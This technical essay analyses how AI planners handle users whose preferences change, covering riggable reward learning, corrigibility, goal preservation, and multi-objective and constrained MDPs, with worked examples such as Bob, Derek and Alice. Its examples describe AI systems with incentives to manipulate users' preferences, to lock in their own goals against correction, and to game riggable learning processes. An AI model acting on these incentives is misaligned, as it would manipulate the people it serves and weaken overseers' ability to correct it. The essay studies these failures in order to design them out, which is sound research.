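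The TI-ignoring case depends on assuming that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions, and state-based, meaning that the score depends on the state of the world and not on which reward function is in force later. To show that a TI-considering agent has no motive to influence the reward function beyond preserving it, Everitt and colleagues also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

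Privacy is plausible when the reward function is a program on a nearby computer, but much less so when it belongs to a person. Suppose Alice's assistant plans by her current wish to eat healthily. Her preferences next month will affect what she buys for herself, and the assistant's current objective scores what she eats. The assistant can therefore affect its reward by influencing her later preferences, so even a TI-ignoring assistant would have a reason to frighten her away from fast food.

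Accepting correction also takes more than having no motive to prevent it. A current-RF agent places no value on being able to achieve a later objective, so it might crush the diamonds if they were in its way. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds the condition that a goal is recursively corrigible if an agent with that goal accepts updates and any agents the goal gives it a reason to create also have recursively corrigible goals. Without this condition, an agent that accepts correction could build a helper that doesn't.

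### Replanning for a person who changes

Carroll and colleagues connect this design to their initial reward objective. The horizon H can be the length of the whole interaction, or it can be how far ahead the AI looks each time it makes a plan. If the AI plans once, the person's initial reward function governs the whole interaction. If it replans at every step, the "initial" function is the one the person has at that step, and the AI chooses the action that maximises

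E[Σ_{τ=t}^{t+H−1} R_{θ_t}(s_τ, a_τ, s_{τ+1})].

They call this essentially identical to TI-ignoring current-RF optimisation. It is also how a naive planner behaves.

The two readings give different results in a story that they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he writes only if his AI assistant encourages him, and once he is a poet he hates it. If the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and his ambition returns. Unhappy Derek's function gives −10 for each step he spends as a poet. Suppose ambitious Derek's gives +10, and both give 0 for any other step. The score depends on whether he is a poet when the step begins. Over six steps, starting with ambitious Derek, the totals are:

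| What the AI does | Ambitious Derek's function | Unhappy Derek's function | Real-time total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourages him | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plans once and always encourages him | +50 | −50 | −50 |
| Replans at every step | +30 | −30 | −30 |

The AI that plans once keeps Derek writing however miserable he becomes. The AI that replans encourages him at the first step, then finds him unhappy and stops. At the third step his ambition is back, so it encourages him again, and this repeats for as long as they interact. The replanning AI always does what Derek currently wants, but the result isn't optimal under either of his reward functions, and his total real-time reward is lower than if the AI had left him alone.

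Similarly, in the paper's clickbait example, an AI that plans once for a trusting user keeps showing clickbait even after the user has become disillusioned. If it replans, it shows the disillusioned user ordinary news.

Derek's case also shows that the two groups of researchers mean different things by an incentive. The AI is trying to make Derek a poet, and his change of mind is a side effect that doesn't help it do so. In the causal diagram, it therefore has no instrumental goal to change his reward function. Yet every policy that is best under ambitious Derek's function does change it, which meets Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive. They chose this broader definition because they doubt that side effects are generally less harmful than deliberate influence. The harm to Derek is the same either way, but the remedies differ, because cutting the causal chain removes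 a motive for influence without preventing influence that occurs as a side effect.

### When the agent is still learning its reward function

So far the agent could always read the current reward function. Usually it has to learn the function from people, and if it also acts during the learning, it may be able to choose what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process ρ by P(R | h, ρ), the probability it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h. They define two properties that a good process should have:

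- A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on the environment μ, and the history is just evidence about μ. Formally, there must be a distribution P(R | η, μ) such that P(R | h, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h) for every h and R.
- A process is unriggable if the agent can't shift the result on average. From any point in the interaction, the expected reward function, Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h, ρ) R, must be the same for every policy π.

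Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Success is worth 10 to a banker and 1 to a doctor, because the banker's reward is easier to earn. If the parents are sure to agree, the process is uninfluenceable, since asking either of them reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the chance of "banker" is one half whichever parent the child asks. It is still influenceable, because the child's choice of parent decides the career when the parents would disagree. If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing which parent to ask.

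Now suppose that asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 point under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point from asking the father. Yet asking the father is 1 point better under each function. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss under all its candidate reward functions, while any riggable process will lead to such a loss under some relabelling of those functions. The real-time objective has a similar fault, since it can rank influencing Bob above leaving him alone even when influencing him scores worse under both of his reward functions.

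Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an agent can still gain by influencing an unriggable one. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want its own side to lose, and it does so because losing on purpose is easier than winning. The process is still unriggable because each goal keeps a probability of one half.

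The researchers also trained agents by Q-learning in a small grid world version of the career example, where each move costs 0.1. They took the mother's answer as the correct one. The standard agent learns from whichever parent it asks first, and if it asks neither, it treats the two careers as equally likely to be right. The counterfactual agent uses the answer the mother would give if asked, whether or not it asks her. Under the correct reward function, they scored:

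| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely | asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first case, the standard agent walks over to ask a question even though it can already predict the answer, because "banker" becomes official only once the question is answered. In the second case, it avoids the question because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding career.

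As with the counterfactual agent, designers can make any learning process uninfluenceable by having the agent learn the reward function that would have resulted under a fixed default policy. If the default is to do nothing, this closely resembles the natural shifts objective, which uses the reward functions the person would have had without the AI. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the default policy. For example, if the assistant's own reminders led Alice to rethink her diet, a counterfactual assistant would keep serving the preferences she would have had without the reminders.

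An alternative is to treat the intended reward function as a fixed fact and everything the user does as evidence about it. The agent then has an incentive to seek better evidence, which is usually good, though it might do so by interrogating the user. This approach also depends on a correct model of how people's behaviour reflects what they want. With the wrong model, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. The more basic difficulty in Bob's case is that a process that reads his reward function at the end of the interaction is riggable, because the AI's actions determine what that function will be. To make the process uninfluenceable, someone must first specify which fixed fact about Bob the AI should learn.

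Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Designers therefore face a trade-off between a process that the agent can't steer and one that they can still repair. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by giving an agent an uninfluenceable process and making it TI-ignoring about changes to that process. The agent would prepare for future corrections but have no motive to stop the user from replacing the way it learns.

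### Commitment devices and goal preservation

A planner that foresees a change in its objective can use a commitment device to limit what its later self can do, or use goal preservation to keep the objective from changing. In the β-δ example, a person who committed on day 0 to waiting for the 10 still wants to get out of the commitment on day 1. If they could have kept their day-0 weights, they would choose to wait even without a commitment. A discounter can't keep its weights fixed because they change with the date, but an agent that can protect its reward function can preserve its objective.

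Goal preservation also achieves what a simple restriction can't. Suppose the agent in the grid world locks the diamond away and then walks past the user. After the user corrects it, the agent can't store the diamond, but it won't store the rock either, so it scores 0 under the first reward function instead of the 9 it would score by walking around the user. To make a lock equally effective, the agent would have to remove every option except storing the rock.

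If a commitment device could force exactly the same actions as goal preservation, the first self would have no reason to prefer either method. Everitt and colleagues treat changing the utility function as just one way for a realistic agent to change its future behaviour, and the agent uses its current utility function to evaluate only that behaviour. The methods differ in how the later self would judge the result. Under a commitment device, a later self with different wishes can object to being constrained, whereas goal preservation prevents that self from coming into being.

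This matters to anyone who wants to correct the plan later. If Alice's assistant refuses to order fast food, she can still complain that evening, and her complaint is evidence that she may have changed her mind for good reasons. If the assistant has instead influenced her so that she never changes her mind (reward lock-in), she won't complain, and her silence will look the same as if she had always been content with her diet.

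## How do multi-objective and constrained models represent conflicting goals?

Alice may want to eat healthily and want fast food on the same evening, rather than at different times, and her assistant then has to deal with both wishes at once. Multi-objective and constrained MDPs are the standard models for such conflicts. Both allow several reward functions, so either might be able to replace a DR-MDP.

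### Keeping the scores separate

A multi-objective MDP (MOMDP) has the same states, actions and transitions as an ordinary MDP, but each step produces a list of n rewards, one for each objective:

(R_1(s, a, s′), R_2(s, a, s′), …, R_n(s, a, s′)).

A trajectory's return vector is the sum of its reward vectors. A policy's expected return vector is the average of these return vectors over the trajectories the policy might produce.

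One policy dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-efficient if no other policy dominates it. There are usually many such policies, and the vectors alone don't rank them. Some methods compute the whole set, and a person then chooses from it. Others scalarise, using a function f to turn each vector into a single number. The most common choice is a weighted sum, w_1v_1 + … + w_nv_n.

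A designer can translate a DR-MDP into a MOMDP by including the cognitive state θ in the state and making each R_θ an objective. Every reward function then scores every step, so the MOMDP includes all eight judgements in Bob's example, whereas a factored MDP could include only four. If the objectives include only reachable reward functions, the DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous exactly when no policy maximises all the objectives at once.

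### Bob's return vectors

As return vectors, the two Bobs' totals over three steps are:

| Times the AI influences Bob | Return vector (natural Bob, influenced Bob) | Lower of the two totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (30, −300) | −300 |
| 1 | (−80, −100) | −100 |
| 2 | (−190, 100) | −190 |
| 3 | (−300, 300) | −300 |

Since neither total can rise without the other falling, every policy is Pareto-efficient, including the randomised ones. Discarding dominated policies therefore doesn't narrow the choice.

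A weighted sum narrows the choice. Let w be the weight on natural Bob's reward function and 1 − w the weight on influenced Bob's. Each act of influence changes the weighted total by −110w + 200(1 − w) = 200 − 310w. The AI should never influence Bob if w is above 20/31 (about 0.645) and should always influence him if w is below that, as it is with equal weights. The threshold is the same at every horizon, but it depends on the scales of the two reward functions. Dividing influenced Bob's scores by ten lowers it to 0.154. A weight of 0.5 therefore represents equal importance only if the two sets of scores are on a common scale.

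A weighted sum also never makes a compromise the single best policy here. When w is exactly 20/31, all policies tie at −87.1, and at any other weight one of the two extremes scores highest. A designer who wants a compromise needs a different f, such as the lower of the two totals. By that measure, influencing Bob exactly once is the best of the four options in the table.

With an f like this, it matters whether the AI applies it before or after taking expectations. If the AI applies f to each trajectory and then averages, the best it can do is −100, by influencing Bob once. If it averages the vectors first, it can do better by randomising. For example, if it influences Bob once for certain and a second time with probability 2/31, both Bobs have an expected total of −87.1, so the lower total is also −87.1. With a weighted sum, the order makes no difference.

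Averaging first makes sense if good runs can make up for bad ones, as they might for a company that cares about its average user. It makes less sense for a single Bob, who will get either (−80, −100) or (−190, 100). In both cases the lower of the two totals is worse than −87.1. The choice also affects which older model can represent the goal. Applying f first gives each trajectory one number, so by the theorem of Carroll and colleagues some ordinary MDP has the same optimal policies. No ordinary MDP can reproduce the result of averaging first, because in an ordinary MDP the value of a lottery over policies is the average of their values, so the lottery can't be better than every one of them, as it is here.

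### What the totals leave out

The return vector contains each Bob's verdict on the whole interaction, but not the order of events. Two of the possible trajectories show why this matters:

| What the AI does | Return vector | Real-time total |
|---|---|---|
| influence, influence, nothing | (−190, 100) | −100 |
| nothing, influence, influence | (−190, 100) | 10 |

Every choice of f gives both trajectories the same number, so no scalarisation of these vectors can reproduce the real-time objective, which separates the trajectories by 110 points. The AI leaves Bob alone once in each trajectory. In the upper row he is influenced at that point and hates it, while in the lower row he is natural and likes it.

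The real-time objective can also select a dominated policy, meaning one that both reward functions score lower than some alternative. In the earlier variant where influenced Bob gives every action a higher score, leaving him alone for three steps earns (30, 300) under the two reward functions, and influencing him twice and then stopping earns (28, 298). The real-time objective still ranks the second policy higher. A weighted sum with positive weights would rank it lower, as it does any policy that both reward functions score lower. In this respect, an ordinary multi-objective method protects Bob better than the usual way of adding θ to the state.

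Carroll and colleagues compare choosing an objective for a DR-MDP to scalarising a MOMDP, since both involve a value judgement. They then name two differences. One is that a MOMDP doesn't keep track of which reward function belonged to which step. That is true of the return vectors above, but a designer can get round it. Since the state includes θ, each objective can be split according to who Bob was when he lived through the step:

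| What the AI does | Natural function, steps lived as natural Bob | Natural function, steps lived as influenced Bob | Influenced function, steps lived as natural Bob | Influenced function, steps lived as influenced Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| influence, influence, nothing | −100 | −90 | 100 | 0 |
| nothing, influence, influence | −90 | −100 | 0 | 100 |

Adding the outer two columns gives the real-time totals, −100 and 10. So a MOMDP can express the real-time objective as a plain sum if it has n² objectives instead of n. Ten cognitive states would require a hundred objectives, which is clumsy but possible. On this point the two models differ by convention in what they record, and adding the extra objectives removes the difference.

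The other difference that Carroll and colleagues name is harder to remove. In a DR-MDP, the objectives that ought to count may depend on the trajectory, because the AI's actions affect which selves come to exist. A typical MOMDP might describe a household robot that serves a married couple, who both have their preferences whatever the robot does. Influenced Bob, by contrast, exists only if the AI creates him, but the vector for never influencing Bob still includes his −300. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether reward functions that the AI could have brought about, but didn't, should count. A designer can build either answer into a MOMDP by making the weights depend on the trajectory. But the definition of a MOMDP doesn't distinguish an objective that the agent brought into force from one that was there from the start, so a designer could easily miss the question.

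### Setting limits

A constrained MDP solves the problem

maximise E[Σ r(s_t, a_t)] subject to E[Σ c_i(s_t, a_t)] ≤ d_i for every i,

where r is the reward for the main goal, c_i is a cost that represents another goal, and d_i is the most of that cost the designer will accept. The usual method gives each limit a price μ_i ≥ 0, called a Lagrange multiplier. The agent then maximises r − Σ μ_i c_i, which is an ordinary reward. Chong, Miller and Adaska give conditions under which this works, in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011). A policy is optimal if it respects every limit, is the best policy for the priced reward, and leaves no allowance unused for any limit whose price is above zero.

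Suppose the AI maximises influenced Bob's expected total over three steps while keeping natural Bob's expected total at −100 or higher. Natural Bob's expected total is 30 − 110k, where k is the expected number of acts of influence, so k can be at most 13/11, or about 1.18. The best policy influences Bob once for certain and a second time with probability 2/11, which gives influenced Bob an expected total of about −63.6. If natural Bob accepted one more point of loss, influenced Bob would gain 200/110, or about 1.82, points.

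In the weighted reward, natural Bob's function has 1.82 times the weight of influenced Bob's, a share of 0.645, which is the same threshold as before. With these weights all policies tie, and the constraint decides between them. A constraint can therefore select a compromise that no weighted sum would single out.

Another advantage of limits is that the designer can state them on natural Bob's own scale, without comparing his points with influenced Bob's. Multiplying influenced Bob's scores by a thousand would raise the limit's Lagrange multiplier but leave the best policy the same. Someone still has to decide which Bob's score to limit and which Bob's to maximise, and swapping them would generally give a different policy.

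The limit holds only on average, though. With probability 2/11 the AI influences Bob twice, and natural Bob's total is then −190, well below the −100 the designer had in mind.

### When a constrained plan comes undone

In an ordinary MDP, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it reaches. This is Bellman's principle, and it means a planner has no reason to abandon its plan. Haviv showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) that a constrained MDP can violate this principle. Chong and colleagues work through the example numerically.

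An agent has to keep its expected share of time in "bad" states at or below 12.5%. It has a 50% chance of landing in a region with no reward, where it spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state y and chooses between two actions. Action a earns $10 a step with very little time in bad states. Action b earns $20 a step with 10% of the time in bad states. At the start, planning to choose b would give an expected share of ½(20% + 10%) = 15%, which is over the limit, so the agent has to plan on a. Once it reaches y, b's share is only 10%, so an agent that solves the problem again from there will switch to b, even though its goals, its discounting and its information about the world are all as it expected.

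Chong and colleagues argue that Bellman's principle survives in a modified form. The agent has used up part of its allowance on the way to y, and the limit that applies at y is 5%. Under that limit, a is still optimal. They suspect that Haviv would object, with good reason, that an agent at y knows it has escaped the unrewarding region, yet the time it might have spent there still restricts what it can do. They also point out that the same rule can loosen the limit unreasonably in states the agent is unlikely to reach. Haviv's remedy is to impose the limit on every path the agent might take, rather than on the average over paths.

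The modified limit is easy to apply if the agent tracks its remaining allowance. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, add this allowance to the state. The best action then depends only on the current state and the remaining allowance, so step-by-step planning works again. The agent also chooses how to divide the remaining allowance among the states it might reach next.

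Some limits produce strange behaviour even when the agent sticks to its plan. In one of Chow and Pavone's examples, a planner has an equal chance of paying 0 or 10 at the first stage, and can then pay 10 at the second. Its total cost would be 10 or 20, with a variance of 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the planner chooses to pay 20 at the second stage whenever it paid nothing at the first. This makes the total always 20 and the variance zero, but only because the planner wastes 10 whenever the first stage costs nothing.

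The limit fails to protect natural Bob if it resets each time the AI replans. Suppose the AI influences Bob at the first step and then replans, again requiring only that natural Bob's total over the remaining steps be at least −100. With two steps left, that permits 1.09 expected acts of influence, so the AI can influence him again. With one step left, it permits exactly one more. Natural Bob ends up with −300, although every plan met the limit when the AI made it. If the AI counted past steps toward the limit, the first act would use up the whole −100, and the remaining two steps would have to total at least zero. The chance of a second act would then be at most 2/11, as in the original plan. A product that restarts the count with each conversation would have the same fault, even if it never changed what Bob wanted.

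### Goals that discount differently

Both Bobs count early and late steps equally. Other goals differ in how much weight they give to the future, and adding them up can then produce a time-inconsistent planner. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, illustrates this with the "Procrastinator's Peril". Each day someone either works or plays. A day of play is worth 0.5, with a discount factor of 0.5. A day of work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9, because its benefits come later anyway. If both goals have a weight of 1, four plans have these values:

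| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. But the calculation comes out the same way every day, so the person always plays, which is the worst of the four plans. This resembles the procrastination of a β-δ discounter, but it comes from adding two goals that discount exponentially at different rates. Each goal would be consistent on its own. Seen from today, tomorrow's play is worth 0.25 and tomorrow's work 0.27, but when tomorrow arrives, they are worth 0.5 and 0.3.

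Pitis proves that no choice of constant weights solves this problem in general. The theorem uses four axioms:

- Expected utility: the preferences behind each goal, and the combined preferences, satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms of rational choice under uncertainty.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers one way of continuing after an action to another exactly when it would still prefer it after taking the action.
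- Pareto indifference: two options that are equally good for every goal are equally good overall.
- Two technical conditions: the method of combining goals works for any set of individual preferences, and every goal can make a difference to the result.

If there are three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, then no combined preference satisfies all four axioms. The core of the proof uses the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that expected utility and Pareto indifference together imply that the combined value is a weighted sum with constant weights. Suppose two plans begin with the same action, and let d_1 and d_2 be the differences between them on the two goals, as measured tomorrow. Today the combined difference is w_1γ_1d_1 + w_2γ_2d_2, where w_1 and w_2 are the weights and γ_1 and γ_2 are the goals' discount factors. Tomorrow it will be w_1d_1 + w_2d_2. Dynamic consistency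 requires these sums to have the same sign for all d_1 and d_2, which is possible only if γ_1 = γ_2.

If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum satisfies all the axioms, so the theorem does not rule out combining the two Bobs' reward functions this way. With fixed weights, the sum is an ordinary reward function, and a plan that maximises it stays optimal until the end. An AI that follows such a plan will still influence Bob if natural Bob's weight is below 0.645.

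Pitis fixes this by letting the weights change with time. After each step, the agent multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor. In the example, the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person works, as planned. For each goal, the agent adds one number y_i to the state. It starts y_i at 1 and multiplies it by γ_i/γ_Σ at each step, where γ_Σ is the discount factor for the combined goal. This takes far less memory than storing the whole history. The axioms don't determine γ_Σ, and Pitis treats how to choose it as a normative question.

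A policy of playing once and then working forever follows a fixed rule after a short initial phase. An earlier paper, *Constrained Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Rewards*, found the same pattern in constrained problems whose objective and limits are sums of rewards with different discount factors. If at least one policy meets the limits, some optimal policy follows a fixed, non-random rule from some step onwards.

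The repaired agent is consistent because it follows the first day's weights forever. This is the initial reward objective applied to weights, and it has the same drawback. Pitis objects that people's preferences change and that later generations shouldn't be stuck with those of their ancestors. The paper's proposed compromise, historical discounting, updates each number by

y_i ← η · y_iγ_i/γ_Σ + (1 − η) · w_i,

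where w_i is the weight that the current decision maker would start with and η is between 0 and 1. At η = 1 the first day's weights rule forever. At η = 0 each day acts for itself. In the paper's test, a person who likes constant play gradually comes to prefer playing once every ten days, with the shift complete on day 10:

| η | What the agent does | Value for the first day's self |
|---|---|---|
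| 0 | plays for 5 days, then every 10 days | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | plays for 3 days, then every 10 days | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | plays once, works for 14 days, then plays every 10 days | 3.105 |
| 1 | plays once, then always works | 3.200 |

At η = 0.9, the first day's self gets 97% of the best possible value, even though the later preferences eventually take over. It loses so little because discounting makes it nearly indifferent to the distant future. Natural Bob doesn't discount, so he would lose much more from a gradual handover.

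The shift in this test follows a fixed schedule, so the agent can't cause it. If the agent could, the same formula would transfer control to the new weights at the same rate, regardless of what caused them.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran use constraints to limit influence itself. In *Constructive Alignment*, the system maximises an estimate of the person's well-being over the whole interaction, within limits on how it may change them. One of these limits, "bounded influence", compares the system's policy π with a baseline policy π_0. The shift in preferences at time t is

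Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_{π_0}[θ_t]),

where d measures the distance between the preference states that the two policies would produce on average. The sum of Δ(t) over the interaction may not exceed a budget B, and no single Δ(t) may exceed a cap δ_max. The baseline need not be inaction. For an educational product, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor.

A budget is more flexible than the constrained real-time objective of Carroll and colleagues, which allows no departure from the path the person's reward function would have taken without the AI. But this budget formula measures the shift in the average preference state, so it can miss large shifts that cancel out.

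Bob's case illustrates the problem. Let natural Bob be 0 and influenced Bob 1, with inaction as the baseline. Δ(t) is then the probability that Bob is influenced at time t, and the sum over three steps is the expected number of acts of influence. Suppose B = 1 and the AI maximises the real-time total. The best policy influences Bob at all three steps with probability 1/3 and otherwise never influences him. The expected number of acts is exactly 1, so the policy stays within the budget even though it may influence Bob three times. Its expected total is ⅔ × 30 + ⅓ × 100 = 53.3, compared with 30 for always leaving him alone. Δ(t) never rises above 1/3, so capping it at 0.35 wouldn't prevent this either. Across many users like Bob, the AI would turn a third of them into committed conspiracy theorists.

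Haviv's remedy works here too. If the budget applied to each person separately, the AI could influence Bob at most once. A single act never earns more than −80, so the AI would leave him alone.

Shifts can also cancel out. If a system pushes half its users to the political left and half to the right by the same amount, the average doesn't move and Δ(t) is zero. Comparing the full distribution of preferences under the two policies would reveal the change. Standard methods for constrained MDPs also may not apply to this formula. A constrained MDP adds up costs that depend on individual states and actions, whereas this formula takes a distance between averages. The two are the same for Bob because he has only two cognitive states and the baseline keeps him in one of them, but in general they differ.

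The budget also doesn't account for the direction of change, so a tutor and a swindler can use up equal amounts of it. Kanwal and Tran partly address this with other limits. "Epistemic integrity" rules out policies that are expected to make people's factual beliefs less accurate where those beliefs shape their preferences. This would presumably exclude conspiracy content. "Reflective endorsement" limits how much the person regrets the interaction at the end. It wouldn't protect Bob, because he has no regrets after being influenced. Kanwal and Tran leave B, d and the baseline for others to specify, and they accept that inaction is a poor baseline for someone already on a harmful path, such as addiction.

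### Weights that follow the user's state

In most multi-objective systems, the designer fixes the weights. In *Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents*, Bo, Feng and colleagues (2026) adjust the weights to the user's state of mind. They train an emotional support chatbot with two objectives, to soothe the user and to help them think more constructively about their problem. Someone in a panic mostly needs soothing, while someone calmer may be ready for advice.

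The researchers train the chatbot on simulated users, each with an emotional state and a cognitive state (how they think about their problem). The weight on cognitive help follows an upside-down U as the user's emotional arousal rises, and the shape of this curve is specific to each user. The weight is 1 at the top of the curve and falls towards 0 when arousal is very high or very low. The weight on soothing is 1 minus the weight on cognitive help.

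The chatbot's replies change these weights. After each reply, the simulator evaluates how well the reply matched the user's current needs, updates the user's state, and computes the next weights from the new state. The change is endogenous, and the user's state plays the role of θ. In effect this is a reward-as-state model, although the paper presents it as a multi-objective one.

However, training gives the chatbot little incentive to steer the weights. For each reply, the simulator plays the conversation forward a few turns (two worked best) and measures the improvement on both objectives. It then combines the improvements using the weights from before the reply. Training compares several candidate replies to the same message using the same weights, so a reply doesn't score higher for making later weights more favourable. This is close to an AI that replans at every step with the person's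 current reward function, as in Derek's story. The weights still move as a side effect, since calming a panicking user makes advice more important at the next turn, which is presumably what the designers want. If training instead added up the scores for every turn of the conversation, each with that turn's weights, the chatbot could score higher by steering users towards moods in which the easier objective counts for more.

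The scoring rule uses the user's weights only if the reply helps on both objectives or harms on both. If the reply helps on one and harms on the other, each objective gets a weight of 0.5, so the user's weights have no effect when the two goals conflict. Equal weights still let a gain on one objective make up for harm on the other, which Bo and colleagues say this exception prevents. Suppose a user's weights are 0.2 for soothing and 0.8 for cognitive help, and a reply scores +10 on soothing and −4 on cognitive help. The user's weights would give a total of 2 − 3.2 = −1.2, but the equal weights give 5 − 2 = +3.

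The moving weights seem to help. On 100 simulated test users, the chatbot's average score for improving their state was 79.1. A version with equal weights throughout scored 74.5, and the strongest rival method, which rewards only emotional improvement, scored 66.9. The comparison with equal weights is biased towards the full method, because the simulated users respond better to replies that match the weights the chatbot trained on. Four human annotators preferred the chatbot's conversations to the rival's on most dimensions, but they didn't compare it with the equal-weights version, so their preference doesn't show that the moving weights were the reason.

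## Can each objective for changing preferences be written in an older model?

A DR-MDP doesn't determine what the AI should do until someone chooses an objective, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight of them. In the table, x_t is the step (s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), and p_t(θ) is the probability that the person would be in cognitive state θ at step t under the inaction policy.

| Objective | What it maximises | Motive | Main flaw |
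|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ_t R_{θ_t}(x_t) | The self who lives through a moment should judge it | Often rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Σ_t R_{θ_H}(x_t) | People judge best in hindsight | Rewards producing a person who approves |
| Initial reward | Σ_t R_{θ_0}(x_t) | If later changes don't count, the AI has no reason to cause them | Ignores real changes of mind, and can cause changes as a side effect |
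| Privileged reward | Σ_t R_{θ*}(x_t) | One reward function, R_{θ*}, is the correct one | Someone has to pick it |
| Natural shifts reward | Σ_t Σ_θ p_t(θ) R_θ(x_t) | People also change without the AI, and those changes should count | Gives up on helping people change for the better |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σ_t R_{θ_t}(x_t), with θ following the path it would take under inaction | Without influence, current wishes are a safe guide | May allow little except inaction |
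| Myopic reward | R_{θ_t}(x_t), one step at a time | An AI that ignores the future can't plan to profit from influence | Can still influence people for an immediate gain, and is less capable |
| ParetoUD | No single total (see below) | The AI should help only in ways that every self accepts | One dissenting self can rule out everything |

UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". A policy is unambiguously desirable if its expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every reachable reward function. The ParetoUD objective is to find an unambiguously desirable policy that no other such policy dominates.

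### Finding the older models

Carroll and colleagues turn an objective into an MDP by putting the whole history in the state, but none of the eight objectives needs all of it. In this table, only the translation of the real-time objective comes from their paper. The others follow from the formulas.

| Objective | Older model | What the state must include | Translation in the 2024 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
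| Real-time | Factored MDP | s, θ | Yes |
| Initial | MDP with one reward function | s, θ, and θ_0 if users start out different | No |
| Privileged | MDP with one reward function | s, θ | No |
| Final | MDP that pays out at the end | s, θ, and a running total for each reward function | No |
| Natural shifts | Non-stationary MDP | s, θ | No |
| Constrained real-time | Constrained MDP | s, θ, and the past path of θ if the natural path is random | No |
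| Myopic | MDP with a horizon of one | s, θ | No |
| ParetoUD | Multi-objective MDP with a minimum for each objective | s, θ | No |

With a finite horizon, the best action can also depend on how many steps are left, so every state should include t.

In the initial and privileged translations, the state usually still has to include the person's current θ, even though the reward doesn't depend on it. Another example from the paper shows why. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than his target. The AI can do nothing, or it can make him anxious about dehydration, which raises his target to three or four. His initial reward function gives −1 to drinking one unit and 0 to drinking two. The AI can get him to drink two only by raising his target to three, and a model without θ could not predict this. Once his target is three, his own reward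 function gives −5 to drinking two units, because he is anxious and still misses his target.

Final reward is harder to translate, because the AI doesn't know which reward function will score the first step until the last step is over. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) warns that some ways of combining objectives break the additivity that step-by-step planning relies on, and this is one of them. Suppose the AI has taken two of its three steps with Bob, and he is now natural:

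| First two steps | Final reward if the AI does nothing last | Final reward if it influences him last |
|---|---|---|
| nothing, nothing | 30 | −100 |
| influence, nothing | −80 | 100 |

Bob is in the same cognitive state in both rows, but the AI should leave him alone in the upper row and influence him in the lower one, so s and θ are not enough to determine what the AI should do.

The state can store a running total for each θ instead of the full history. Let y_θ be the total reward so far according to R_θ. After each step the AI adds R_θ(x_t) to y_θ for every θ, and at the end it receives y_{θ_H}. Each update depends only on the latest step, so s, θ and the running totals make a valid MDP state. Over twenty steps, Bob's problem then has 381 states in which the AI has to act, compared with more than a million when the states are histories.

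Multi-objective researchers already use such "augmented states", which combine the state of the environment with the rewards so far. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) points out that the need for them doesn't depend on the learning algorithm, and that an agent using them must keep receiving rewards after deployment. For final reward, the AI therefore has to know how every reachable self would score each event as it happens.

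A model can sometimes handle infinitely many reward functions by tracking only a few totals. In a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapt, the player's reward is the change in score, plus θ for each onion delivered and 1 − θ for each plate, where θ can be any number from 0 to 1. Running totals of points, onions and plates are enough to compute the final reward for any θ. Delivering onions makes the player enjoy onions more, and each soup takes three onions but only one plate. A robot that maximises final reward therefore has an incentive to block the plates until the player gives up and delivers onions.

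### Natural change, limits and short horizons

The natural shifts objective needs no running totals, because the AI's actions can't affect p_t(θ). The designer can work out these probabilities in advance by simulating inaction. The reward for step t is then r_t = Σ_θ p_t(θ) R_θ, which gives a non-stationary MDP with a known schedule.

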